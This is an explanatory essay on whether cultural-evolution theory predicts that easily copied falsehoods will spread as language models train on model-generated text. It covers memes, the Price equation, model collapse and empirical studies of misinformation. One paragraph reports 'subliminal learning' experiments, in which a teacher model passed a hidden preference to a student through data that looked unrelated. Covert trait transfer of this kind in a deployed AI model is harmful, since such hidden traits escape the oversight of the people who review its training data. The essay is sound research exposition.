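# Does cultural selection theory predict that false but easily copied content will dominate when language models learn from other models' outputs?

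## The prediction and the background it needs

Cultural selection theory is a family of theories about why some ideas, phrases and practices spread through a population while others disappear. These theories start from the premise that people learn most of what they know from other people. Some versions of an idea, called variants, are copied more than others and come to make up a larger share of what people say and do. A variant can succeed without being true, so a wrong explanation may outlast a correct one if it takes a sentence to state rather than a page.

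Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. People used to write almost all of it. Models now write a growing part, so a new model learns partly from its predecessors. Taken together, the theory and the practice seem to support a forecast:

1. Ideas persist because learners copy them, and the variants that leave the most copies prevail.
2. The features that help a variant leave copies, such as brevity, familiarity or emotional pull, are not the same thing as truth.
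3. Language models copy ideas from text, and other models now write much of that text.
4. As models go on copying models, false statements that are easy to copy will crowd out true statements that are harder to copy.

The fourth step is the prediction, and the first three steps don't fully support it. The missing premises are easier to see with some knowledge of the theory and of how developers train language models.

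### Two theories of how ideas spread

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the theory its best-known form in chapter 11 of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that passes from brain to brain by imitation, much as a gene passes from body to body by reproduction. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. He held that anything that spreads by copying does well if it lasts a long time (longevity), produces many copies (fecundity) and is copied accurately (copying fidelity).

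*"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title* (2025) applies Dawkins's three properties to a fashion in computer science paper titles. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other researchers began to copy the pattern of its title. The study counts 717 papers that use the pattern, over more than eight years and with little change in its form. Truth is not one of the three properties, and the count would be the same if every title were false.

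Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) uses mathematical methods from population genetics to track how the share of each variant in a population changes under different rules of learning. Under content bias, learners adopt a variant because its content appeals to them. Conformist learners copy whatever is common, and payoff-biased learners copy whoever does best. Conformity strengthens the majority view whether or not it is correct, while copying the successful can spread accurate beliefs if those who hold them tend to do better. Boyd and Richerson's approach therefore supports the prediction only conditionally, because whether falsehoods dominate depends on the rule of learning.

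Shares also change by chance. A rare variant can vanish because nobody happened to copy it. Biologists call this drift and distinguish it from selection, in which some variants leave more copies for a reason. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies this distinction to text that models write. Repeated reuse of finite samples removes rare forms even when nobody prefers any particular content. Publication, ranking and verification add selection, and in Riis's mathematical framework the result depends on what they select for.

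### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, as Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, set out:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

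Training adjusts the values to make the training text as probable as possible. Suppose a hundred passages contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and seventy continue with Canberra, which is correct, and thirty with Sydney. A model that fits those passages exactly will give Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. Riis proves that, in general, a learner recovers the probabilities in the text if it can represent them and it minimises its error in predicting the next token, a measure that has no separate term for truth.

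The model writes by drawing tokens according to their probabilities. If the model in the example wrote a hundred new passages, about thirty would name Sydney, and a later model could learn from those. The number depends partly on a parameter called temperature, which the developer sets. A low temperature favours the likelier tokens, and at the lowest setting all hundred passages would name Canberra. If Sydney had been the majority answer, the same setting would spread the error.

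Language models are trained in several stages, which *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes for a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pre-training, the next-token prediction just described, takes most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. The largest of the six trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. Mid-training continues in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. Post-training matters for the prediction because a verifier can reward something other than resemblance to existing text.

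### Routes from model output to training text

Some developers deliberately use models to write training text, known as synthetic data. One motive is scarcity. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a shift at the leading edge of the field from a shortage of computing to a shortage of human-written text, and treats synthetic data as a practical way around it. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, almost half the size of the 22-trillion-token corpus that four of its models share.

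These tokens include worked mathematics, dialogues, games and rewritten passages, and much of that text makes no factual claim about the world. A synthetic corpus can also draw on human sources. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open pre-training corpus of entirely synthetic text built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The share of synthetic text in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how far it has drifted from what people wrote.

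In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a smaller and cheaper model. The student can also pick up traits that do not appear to be in the text. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it produce data with no semantic connection to owls. A student trained on the data acquired the preference too. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. This result fits poorly with a theory in which ideas spread through their visible content, because a reader could not have identified what the student was copying.

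The remaining route is accidental. People publish text that a model wrote or revised, and developers later collect it with the rest of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used 5.1 million pages from crawls made between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the mistakes of AI-detection software. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. Such text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent of pages on the most connected ones.

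These figures are shares of pages, not words, and they include pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. They don't measure accuracy, but they show that a developer who collects web text today also collects a good deal of model output, whether they want it or not.

Researchers usually reduce the whole process to a lineage, a sequence of models in which each one trains partly on text from the one before. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes each generation's corpus as a fraction *f* of fresh data, which people have written about the world, and a fraction 1 − *f* of synthetic data from the previous model. When *f* is zero, the loop is closed. Models in closed loops tend to lose quality and variety, a result known as model collapse, although authors define the term in several ways. Collapse is different from the spread of falsehood, since a model could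 lose most of its vocabulary and still produce no false statements.

### Who connected the theory to language models

The link between cultural evolution and model collapse goes back at least to *Machine culture*, a paper by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues that *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted in October 2023. The paper defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and proposes a research programme around three processes: variation (machines produce new ideas), transmission (they pass ideas on) and selection (they influence which ideas people adopt, and people choose among machines).

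Their explanation of model collapse draws on research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced. A learner that slightly favours the more common categories passes on a slightly narrower range, and repetition amplifies the bias. They suggest that human culture may avoid this narrowing through habits that counteract the bias, such as conforming to local rather than global majorities.

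*Machine culture* also comes close to making this prediction. Its table of tentative conjectures lists the "spread of highly believable myths" as a possible side effect of adapting models to human feedback, since people may prefer a machine that tells them stories they find intuitive. But the same table lists better retrieval and more faithful transmission of documented knowledge as another possible effect of language models. The programme leaves open which effect will be stronger.

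Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths published a one-page letter in *Nature* on 19 September 2024 that later authors often cite. Catalogues list it under two titles, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* and *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*. Griffiths had also co-written *Machine culture*.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) mistakenly attributes the letter to Shumailov and colleagues. Their work is a separate research article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* two months before the letter appeared. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) credits the letter correctly and cites it for the suggestion that findings from cognitive science can help prevent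 collapse.

Guo and colleagues summarise its argument as a trade-off in human language, which has to be simple enough to learn and expressive enough to communicate with. On this view, training on a model's own output keeps the pressure towards simplicity without the need to communicate. This argument concerns the structure of language and does not imply that false sentences will outlast true ones. Most of the work that followed it does not imply this either. Guo and colleagues' own experiments, for instance, track word forms and sentence patterns.

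*Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a more general worry. It notes that language models can replicate memes easily and quickly, and warns that memes that do not serve human well-being may gain influence over how people think. But easy copying alone gives falsehoods no advantage, because true statements are just as easy to copy.

### What "untrue" and "dominate" mean

A false statement may have been false when it was written, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", or it may have been true then and become false since. "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" was true until 31 January 2020, but even an exact copy of that sentence is false today.

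Le builds a theory on a related contrast between worse copies of something still true, which better copying would repair, and exact copies of something no longer true, where better copying only preserves the error. A fact can also drop out of the training text. The next model then lacks that fact but hasn't learned a false one, though it may invent one if it answers anyway.

"Dominate" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that false answers outnumber the true one on a given question, or that false statements outnumber true ones across the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus covers a thousand questions. It has ten statements on each of 900 obscure questions, all false, and a thousand statements on each of the other 100, all true. False answers then dominate on 90 percent of the questions but make up only about 8 percent of the statements.

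Conversely, falsehoods can make up most of a corpus while prevailing on few questions. If 990 questions have ten statements each, all true, and another ten questions have 3,000 statements each, nine-tenths of them false, then falsehoods make up about two-thirds of the corpus but prevail on 1 percent of the questions.

Selection acts among rival answers to the same question, so the question-by-question sense is the natural one for the theory and the one to assume unless an author claims more. It is also the sense that matters to someone who asks a model a single question.

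### What the evidence has to settle

The argument has a gap between its second step and its fourth. Even if copying success (the average number of copies that one instance of a variant leaves in the next generation) is not the same as truth, the two need not be opposed. They might be unrelated, or true variants might tend to leave more copies.

Even if copying success has nothing to do with truth, a false answer is likely to win, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. Suppose one true answer and nine false ones are in circulation. Each has the same chance of being the one that copies best, so the odds are nine to one that a false answer wins in the long run. This is probably the best case for the prediction, but it depends entirely on truth and copying success being unrelated, and there are reasons to doubt that. People who check a fact independently tend to arrive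 at the same answer, while their mistakes differ. This makes the true answer more common in the text than any single mistake, and may make it easier to learn.

The prediction needs evidence that language models copy false variants more successfully than competing true ones. It also needs copying to be faithful enough for that advantage to build up. If models reshape what they learn to fit their own tendencies, those tendencies will determine the outcome, and an easily copied falsehood may not survive in recognisable form.

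Developers rarely train on raw model output. They use filters, meaning any rules, graders or checks used to decide which synthetic text to keep. A filter that tests for correctness makes false content less likely to dominate, while one that rewards plausible or pleasing text may make it more likely.

Finally, the loop must be closed enough that fresh data cannot correct the errors. Le observes that the remedies known to work against model collapse all bring in information from outside the lineage, and that the theory behind them assumes this information will be available. But the people who would write that information increasingly ask a model instead of finding out for themselves.

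## What selection models say about true and false ideas

A selection model tracks how many copies each variant leaves, so truth matters only if it changes that number. Finding out whether a true or a false idea will spread further therefore requires counting copies. Dawkins (1976) argued in *The Selfish Gene* that a cultural trait may have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself", whatever it does for the people who carry it. Susan Blackmore takes the same view in *Gene and Meme*, calling memes selfish in the same sense as genes.

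### Longevity, fecundity and fidelity

Dawkins thought fecundity was much more important than the longevity of any single copy, which he thought probably mattered little. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his brain would die with him, and the one in his printed songbook would not last much longer, but he expected the tune to survive for centuries because people keep making new copies. He admitted to being "on shaky ground" about the third property, fidelity, since people usually change an idea when they pass it on.

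Fecundity multiplied by fidelity gives the number of faithful copies that one instance leaves, and longevity adds the original if it is still in circulation a generation later. Suppose people copy a true explanation 12 times, but only 70 percent of the copies are faithful because many people drop a qualification. They copy a false slogan 10 times, with 90 percent fidelity. The slogan leaves 9 faithful copies and the explanation leaves 8.4, even though people copied the explanation more often. If every original explanation also survived into the next generation and no original slogan did, the explanation would lead by 9.4 to 9.

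Dawkins gives the words of "Auld Lang Syne" as an example of an error that spread. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins suggests that the hiss of the "s" and the hard "k" carry across a crowded room, so a child who doesn't know the words hears the wrong version more clearly and joins in with it. On this account, nobody prefers the error, and the children are trying to learn the right words. The explanation is a guess, but it shows how a mistake could spread purely because it is easier to pick up.

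Longevity may deserve more weight than Dawkins gave it. In *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, Ramsey and De Block separate a variant's transmissibility, the chance that someone adopts it on meeting it, from its stickiness, the chance that someone who holds it keeps it. Suppose that each time people meet a catchy claim, 90 percent of those who don't hold it adopt it, and half of those who do hold it give it up. For a duller claim, the figures are 30 percent and 5 percent. If nobody holds either claim at first, 90 percent of people hold the catchy one after one encounter and 30 percent hold the dull one. After four encounters, the figures are 63 and 70 percent, so which claim is more successful depends on how often people meet them.

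### Two rival answers over many generations

Small differences in copying success matter because they compound. In the usual method, which McElreath and Henrich (2006) describe in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, the modeller specifies the population, the life cycle and the competing variants, then writes a recursion, an equation that calculates each variant's share in the next generation from the shares in the current one.

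The simplest case has one question with one true and one false answer. Let *f* be the share of false answers, and let W_F and W_T be the copying success of the false and the true answer. In the next generation the share of false answers is

f′ = f × W_F / (f × W_F + (1 − f) × W_T)

Dividing this by the share of true answers gives a simpler rule for the odds:

f′ / (1 − f′) = (W_F / W_T) × f / (1 − f)

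Each generation multiplies the odds of the false answer by the same ratio, R = W_F / W_T. If R is 1.1, a false answer leaves 10 percent more copies than a true one. False answers that start at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, then make up only 2.6 percent after ten generations. They pass half in generation 49, when 1.1^49 first exceeds 99, and reach 99 percent in generation 97. The slogan in the earlier example, with a ratio of 9 to 8.4, would need 67 generations to pass half from the same start.

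If true answers leave more copies, false ones die out by the same arithmetic. If the ratio is exactly 1, the shares change only by drift. At one round of training a year, 49 generations of language models would take about half a century, and a 10 percent advantage would have to hold steady throughout.

It would also have to escape correction. Suppose that in every generation someone replaces a share *c* of the false copies with true ones. While false answers are rare, their odds grow by a factor of R × (1 − c), so they can spread only if that product is greater than 1. The threshold is

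c = 1 − 1/R

which is about 9 percent when R is 1.1. Above the threshold the false answer dies out even if it starts as the majority, because each correction removes a false copy and adds a true one.

Below the threshold, the false answer persists but doesn't take over completely, settling at a share of (R(1 − c) − 1) / (R − 1). With a ratio of 1.1 and 5 percent correction, that share is 45 percent. The false answer outnumbers the true one only if correction is less than half the threshold.

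| Copying success of false relative to true | Generations to pass half from 1%, without correction | Correction that keeps false answers below half | Correction that eliminates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 233 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.1 | 49 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 12 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 25% | 50% |

Modest correction is therefore enough to offset a modest copying advantage. In these figures, correction never turns a true answer into a false one. If it sometimes did, a few false answers would always remain. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the same kind of balance in biology with the roles reversed, where selection improves a trait and imperfect transmission degrades it.

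A false idea can also spread by making people less likely to correct it. Dawkins argued that blind faith survives this way, by discouraging people from looking for evidence. In the model, a false answer with a ratio of 1.1 dies out if people correct 10 percent of its copies. If it discourages checking enough that they correct only 4 percent, its share settles at 56 percent, even though it is no more attractive than before.

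### The Price equation

The two-variant recurrence allows for alteration only through the correction rate, but learners can also turn true statements into false ones. An equation that George Price published in 1970 covers every case. Score each statement *z* = 1 if it is true and *z* = 0 if it is false, so that the average score is the share of true statements. Let W be the number of copies each statement leaves, including altered ones. Then, with a bar marking an average and Δ a change,

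W̄ × Δz̄ = cov(W, z) + E(W × Δz)

The left side is the change in the share of true statements, multiplied by the average number of copies. The covariance on the right is the selection term, which is positive if true statements leave more copies than false ones. With scores of 0 and 1, it equals z̄(1 − z̄)(W_T − W_F), so selection is fastest when true and false statements are equally common. The transmission term, E(W × Δz), is the net effect of alterations, weighted by the number of copies each statement leaves. *The Price equation program* (2018) works through the case where copying never changes a type, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for all the change.

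The explanation and the slogan show why both terms matter. Suppose they start equally common and every altered copy of one becomes the other. The explanation leaves 12 copies and the slogan leaves 10, for an average of 11.

- The selection term is 0.5 × 0.5 × (12 − 10) = +0.5.
- The transmission term is −1.8 from explanations that became slogans and +0.5 from slogans that became explanations, a total of −1.3.
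- The share of true statements changes by (0.5 − 1.3) / 11, or about −7 percentage points, from 50 to 43 percent.

Selection favours the true explanation here, but it still becomes less common because careless copying keeps turning it into the false slogan. If the rates stayed the same, true statements would settle at about 31 percent.

If the altered copies had dropped out of circulation instead, the comparison would have been 8.4 faithful copies against 9, and selection would have favoured the slogan. The same facts also allow more than one way to divide the change between selection and transmission. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) compares the standard division with an alternative that the philosopher Samir Okasha preferred because it keeps all effects of fitness out of the transmission term. Frank sees advantages and drawbacks in both. The claim that "selection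 favours falsehood" is therefore incomplete until its author says which copies count.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses the equation to show how little a trend reveals about its cause. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation, and followed the entropy of their songs. Low-entropy songs are repetitive and predictable, and so easier to learn. He ran three versions:

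- Singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, and learners copied without bias.
- Learners chose their teachers at random but simplified what they had heard.
- Singers with more complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that complexity fell anyway.

The three falling curves look almost identical, but selection caused the first decline, did not affect the second and worked against the third. Truth could decline in the same way as in the third case. Readers might seek out the most careful writers and still spread falsehoods, because they lose the careful part when they repeat what they have read.

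Genetics rarely has this problem, because DNA replication works the same way whatever the DNA encodes, and the transmission term is usually close to zero. A lasting trend in a trait is then good evidence of selection. Nettle argues that people forget, infer and improve in consistent directions, so researchers studying culture cannot assume that the transmission term is zero. The term includes any tendency of learners to shift what they copy towards particular forms, called attractors.

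He also accepts the common complaint that the equation is a tautology. It redescribes a change that has already happened, and we can't use it alone to predict the next generation, for which both terms may differ. The equation is useful because it identifies what we would need to predict anything about truth from cultural selection theory: the covariance between truth and copying success, the net effect of alteration, and some reason to think that both will persist.

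A covariance doesn't identify a cause either. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a trait may cause high fitness, fitness may cause the trait, or a third factor may cause both. The popularity of a topic could be that third factor. Suppose a popular topic has 80 true statements and 20 false ones, and an obscure topic has 20 true and 80 false. On the popular topic, each true statement leaves 10 copies on average and each false one leaves 11. On the obscure topic, each true statement leaves 1 and each false one 1.1. False statements do better on both topics, so the share of true ones falls from 80 to 78 percent on the popular topic and from 20 to 19 percent on the obscure one. But the share of true statements overall rises from 50 to 73 percent, because the popular topic, where most statements are true, grows much faster.

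The overall covariance between truth and copying success is positive in this example, even though false answers are copied more than true ones on every question. A rise or fall in a corpus's average accuracy therefore does not settle whether the prediction holds question by question.

### Boyd and Richerson's forces

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Boyd and Richerson describe forces that may determine the two terms. Mesoudi (2017), in *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel*, compares these forces with those of genetic evolution. Content bias resembles natural selection among genes, but guided variation, conformity and the copying of successful people have no genetic equivalent in his table. Whether these forces favor true ideas depends on the circumstances.

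Guided variation happens when people learn something from others, modify it using their own experience or reasoning, and pass on the modified version. It belongs to the transmission term and is a natural source of the correction rate *c* in the two-variant model. For example, a cook who inherits a recipe with the wrong baking time will soon correct it, and later cooks will learn the better version. Guided variation helps true variants when learners can test what they were told and the test gives a clear result. When they can't test it, as people retelling a historical event rarely can, they may "correct" it towards what they already expected, which helps the truth only if their expectations are accurate.

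Mesoudi mentions two sources of content bias, memorability and effectiveness. Memorability has no necessary connection with truth, and it puts true variants at a disadvantage whenever the accurate answer is long, technical or dull. Effectiveness usually favours true variants, because false beliefs about how to build a boat tend to produce bad boats. That advantage depends on quick and visible results, which a false belief about the origin of the stars doesn't produce.

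The balance can also change with time. Nettle gives the example of populist policies that appeal to people on first hearing but lose that appeal under sustained argument. Whether they spread depends on the ratio of reasoned conversations to sound bites in a social network.

Conformist bias makes learners adopt common variants more often than the variants' shares would predict. Suppose each learner asks three people at random and adopts the majority answer. If a share *p* of the population holds the true answer, the next share is 3p² − 2p³. A true answer at 60 percent rises to 65 percent after one generation and passes 99 percent after six. Starting from 40 percent, it falls below 1 percent in the same time. Conformity therefore helps truths that most people already accept, but it suppresses new discoveries and new falsehoods equally. The false answer that started at 1 percent in the earlier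 example would drop to 0.03 percent in one generation, and a 10 percent advantage in copying would not prevent its decline.

Conformity can also make copying more accurate. McElreath and Henrich report a model in which learners with a conformist bias greatly reduce the average error in what they learn by combining information from several people. One person's mistake disappears if the others did not make it. This protects true statements from random mistakes, but not from a mistake that everyone makes.

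Prestige-biased learners copy people whom others admire, and payoff-biased learners copy successful people. Both biases help true beliefs spread when admiration or success depends on being right, as it does for a navigator whose ships arrive, but hinder them when it depends on something else. Learners often cannot tell which of a successful person's beliefs produced the success, so they may also adopt irrelevant ones. Irons, in a critique of the theory, describes people as imitating behaviour they perceive to be effective, and that perception can be wrong.

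Prestige is hard to model. Richerson and Boyd (2005), in *Not By Genes Alone*, note that some of it comes from personal charisma and some from institutional office, and that it may be highly local. They write that they have "no idea" how many varieties of prestige-based imitation exist. The correlation between prestige and accuracy presumably varies among them, so one cannot say whether prestige generally favors true or false ideas.

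Natural selection also acts on culture, through the survival and reproduction of the people who carry it. It removes some dangerous falsehoods, since people who believe that a poisonous mushroom is edible have fewer chances to teach others. But it favors useful beliefs, which need not be true. The belief that all red mushrooms are deadly is false, but it keeps a family from eating the poisonous ones, and the family misses only a few good meals.

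Natural selection is also too slow to explain much cultural change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives an example from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. The average number of children per woman in Italy fell from around five to two in the nineteenth century, and natural selection is an extremely implausible explanation for that decline. Dawkins observed that cultural success can work against biological success. Priests can pass on celibacy to others without having children.

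Richerson and Boyd concede that the quantitative roles of these forces in concrete cases "are scarcely known". Conformity may protect a true idea that is less appealing than its rivals, but the outcome can't be calculated from the recurrence without numbers for both conformity and appeal. Language models complicate this further because the forces may act at different points. For example, a developer who filters training text imposes a form of selection that the model does not.

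### Inferring fitness from success

Joseph Henrich, Boyd and Richerson warned in 2008 against inferring a variant's cultural fitness from its successful transmission. An idea may have spread because learners found it appealing, because a prestigious person happened to hold it, because learners kept reinventing it, or because of drift. In Nettle's third simulation, simple songs took over although they attracted fewer learners, so inferring their fitness from their spread would get the direction of selection wrong.

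The inference is also circular if it is then used as an explanation. If the only evidence that a false idea was easy to copy is that it spread, saying that it spread because it was easy to copy explains nothing. Ramsey and De Block quote the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who said of the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony that if they are a powerful meme only because they are common, "we have achieved no insight". The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly complained that theorists of cultural evolution don't explain what makes ideas differ in fitness. Dawkins's suggestions for measuring a meme's survival value have the same problem, because he proposed counting citations of a scientific idea, people whistling a tune, or sales of a style of shoe, all of which measure spread.

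The prediction about language models is open to the same objection. If a later model repeats a falsehood more often than an earlier one did, that doesn't by itself show that the falsehood copied well. The later model's training text may have contained more examples of it for unrelated reasons, or the model may have made the same mistake independently. If people call whichever claims dominate "easily copied", no result could count against the prediction.

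Some critics have concluded that cultural fitness is too confused a concept to be useful. One problem is that the field has not settled on a definition. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues note the lack of an agreed formal framework and use the Price equation to propose one. Ramsey and De Block defend the concept, mainly by arguing that biologists face similar problems and manage them. One objection is that culture has no clear generations, since an abandoned idea can come back into use. They reply that researchers can measure change per unit of time, as biologists often do. This objection has less force for language models, whose generations are distinct.

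Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. Ramsey and De Block would count the people who adopt a variant and treat printed or stored copies only as evidence of its success. Otherwise, someone who photocopied a drawing of a T-shirt a hundred times a day would greatly increase the design's fitness without affecting anyone else. This approach suits human culture better than training text. A thousand copies of a statement can influence the next model even if no person has read them, so an account of model training has to count the copies themselves. That count doesn't measure how much each copy adds to what the model learns.

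Copying success may also depend on which rivals are present. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson constructed a case in which variant 1 is evenly matched with both variant 2 and variant 3, yet variant 3 beats variant 2. They concluded that cultural fitness can be meaningless when people have few opportunities to learn. Ramsey and De Block answer that trees could behave the same way. Douglas fir might coexist with hemlock in one forest and with spruce in another, although spruce would drive out hemlock if the two grew together. In their view, fitness describes a variant in a particular setting. In the two-variant model, a ratio measured between one true and one false answer may therefore not hold once a second false answer competes with them.

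To avoid circular reasoning, researchers must measure copying success separately from the spread it is meant to explain. Dawkins suggested an experiment in which a few people would begin singing "God saves our gracious Queen", with the intrusive "s", and others would watch whether it caught on. Nettle describes studies that separate the two terms of the Price equation. In one, members of the public chose among computer-generated tunes, so faulty memory could not affect the result. In another, people reproduced rhythms along a chain, so any changes came from memory rather than choice. Eriksson and Coultas separately measured which stories people chose to read and how people changed the stories they retold, and found that both effects favoured disgusting content.

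## When false ideas have spread among people, and when they have not

The best-studied cases of false ideas spreading among people come from medicine, urban legends and social media. Researchers in these areas have tried to calculate or measure what helps a falsehood get copied, instead of inferring it from the falsehood's popularity.

### Remedies that do not work

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show that a useless remedy can spread further than one that works, even though the people who try it have good reason to give it up. In the model, people pick up a remedy by seeing someone else use it. If the remedy fails, the patient stays sick for longer, so more people see them using it.

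In the simplest version, a patient wins converts at a constant rate *a* until they recover, abandon the remedy or die. The average number of converts per user is

w = a / (d + h + s + t)

where *d* is the death rate, *h* the rate at which patients abandon the remedy, *s* the natural rate of recovery and *t* the extra recovery that the remedy brings. A useless remedy has a *t* of zero and a harmful one a negative *t*. Patients who recover slowly lose faith sooner, so *h* rises as *t* falls.

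With the default parameters, a patient converts 12 people to a remedy per year of illness and recovers naturally after two months on average. Patients abandon a useless remedy at a rate of two per year, so each user converts 12 / 8.02 = 1.50 people. Few patients abandon a remedy that doubles the recovery rate, but they use it for only about a month before recovering, so each converts 12 / 12.12 = 0.99 people. A remedy eventually dies out if each user converts fewer than one person on average, so the effective remedy disappears while the useless one spreads.

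The useless remedy spreads more when *t* is greater than the difference between the two abandonment rates, because faster recovery then shortens the time patients display the effective remedy by more than the lower abandonment rate lengthens it. With these values, that happens if patients would keep using a useless remedy for more than about eight weeks on average. Tanaka and colleagues chose an abandonment rate at which a remedy with no effect spreads most, so the figures show that this outcome is possible, not that it is common.

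The result also depends on users hiding the remedy once they are well and never falling ill again. The formulas for the more general versions of the model, with the same default values, reverse it:

| Conditions | Converts per user, useless remedy | Converts per user, remedy that doubles the recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| One illness; users display the remedy only while ill | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| One illness; users also display it after recovery, at a tenth of the rate | 1.9 | 11.3 |
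| Illness returns after six months on average; users display the remedy only while ill | 2.4 | 15.4 |

A little praise from people who have recovered is therefore enough to put the effective remedy far ahead.

In Tanaka and colleagues' model, observers copy the treatments they see without judging whether they work. They defend this assumption by noting that it is hard to tell whether another patient has the same condition or would have recovered anyway. They reject the idea that useless remedies spread as selfish memes, since people would then have to prefer treatments that fail. Useless remedies have no special appeal in the model and gain new users only because they leave people ill.

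*The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* (Hong 2023) describes another way useless remedies can get credit for recoveries that effective ones caused. Patients try one treatment, switch to another if they lose patience before recovering, and credit whichever they used last. Suppose 90 percent of those who start with the better treatment recover before losing patience, against 40 percent of those who start with the worse one. If newcomers adopt whatever others credit, the share of people who credit the better treatment settles at 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 86 percent. The mistaken belief never dies out, but it remains a minority view as long as the better treatment more often works before patients lose patience.

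Western doctors used bloodletting as a main therapy for centuries, although it was ineffective and even dangerous. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier investigated its success in a study published in 2015. They considered whether it had worked, whether prestigious physicians had sustained it, or whether people found it intuitive. Anthropological records showed that many unrelated cultures let blood, for different ailments and in different ways. Neither the prestige of Western physicians nor medical success alone can explain this.

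In one experiment, Americans, whose culture no longer practises bloodletting, passed stories along a chain. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. That makes bloodletting look like an attractor. However, the experiments measured how people retell stories, not whether they would agree to undergo the treatment.

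### Urban legends

Urban legends are stories that people tell as true, often about a friend of a friend. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) asked whether these stories spread because they inform people or because they arouse emotion, and chose disgust as the emotion to test.

In the first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends. Students were more willing to pass on a story if it disgusted them (coefficient 0.27, controlling for other qualities of the story). Plausibility mattered slightly more (0.34), and interest mattered most (0.49). When the analysis included only emotions, disgust made no significant difference.

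The second study comes closer to testing rival variants against each other. Another 42 students read 12 legends, each in a mild, medium or strong version. In one legend, a man opens a soda with a dead rat in it. He either notices the smell and doesn't drink, drinks some of the liquid, or swallows pieces of the rat as well. Students rated their willingness to pass on the strong versions 0.71 points higher than the mild ones, and the strong version scored higher in 10 of the 12 stories. The medium versions did no better than the mild ones. Students preferred to pass on the strong versions even though they rated them the least plausible.

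People may not repeat the stories they say they would, so Heath and colleagues also looked for 76 disgusting legends on ten websites that collect such stories. Each additional disgusting element, such as eating something contaminated, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20 percent. Plausibility had no significant effect. The sites' owners choose what to list, often to debunk it, so this is an indirect measure of what people tell each other.

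Emotions other than disgust also have this effect. In an experiment reported by Stubbersfield, 120 people read and recalled legends in chains of three. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Emotion may therefore make copies more accurate as well as more numerous.

None of these studies compared true stories with false ones. A true story can also be disgusting, and would presumably benefit in the same way. The philosopher Maarten Boudry describes an indirect advantage that false stories have. Reality is often dull, while people who make things up can make them as exciting as they like.

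### True and false news on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared about 126,000 cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets from a single original post, from 2006 to 2017. About 3 million people had tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. Six fact-checking organisations rated the stories' accuracy, and their verdicts agreed 95 to 98 percent of the time.

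True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after controlling for the age, activity and followers of the account that posted them. The users who spread falsehoods had fewer followers, so well-connected accounts don't explain the difference. Bots don't explain it either, because they accelerated true and false stories about equally.

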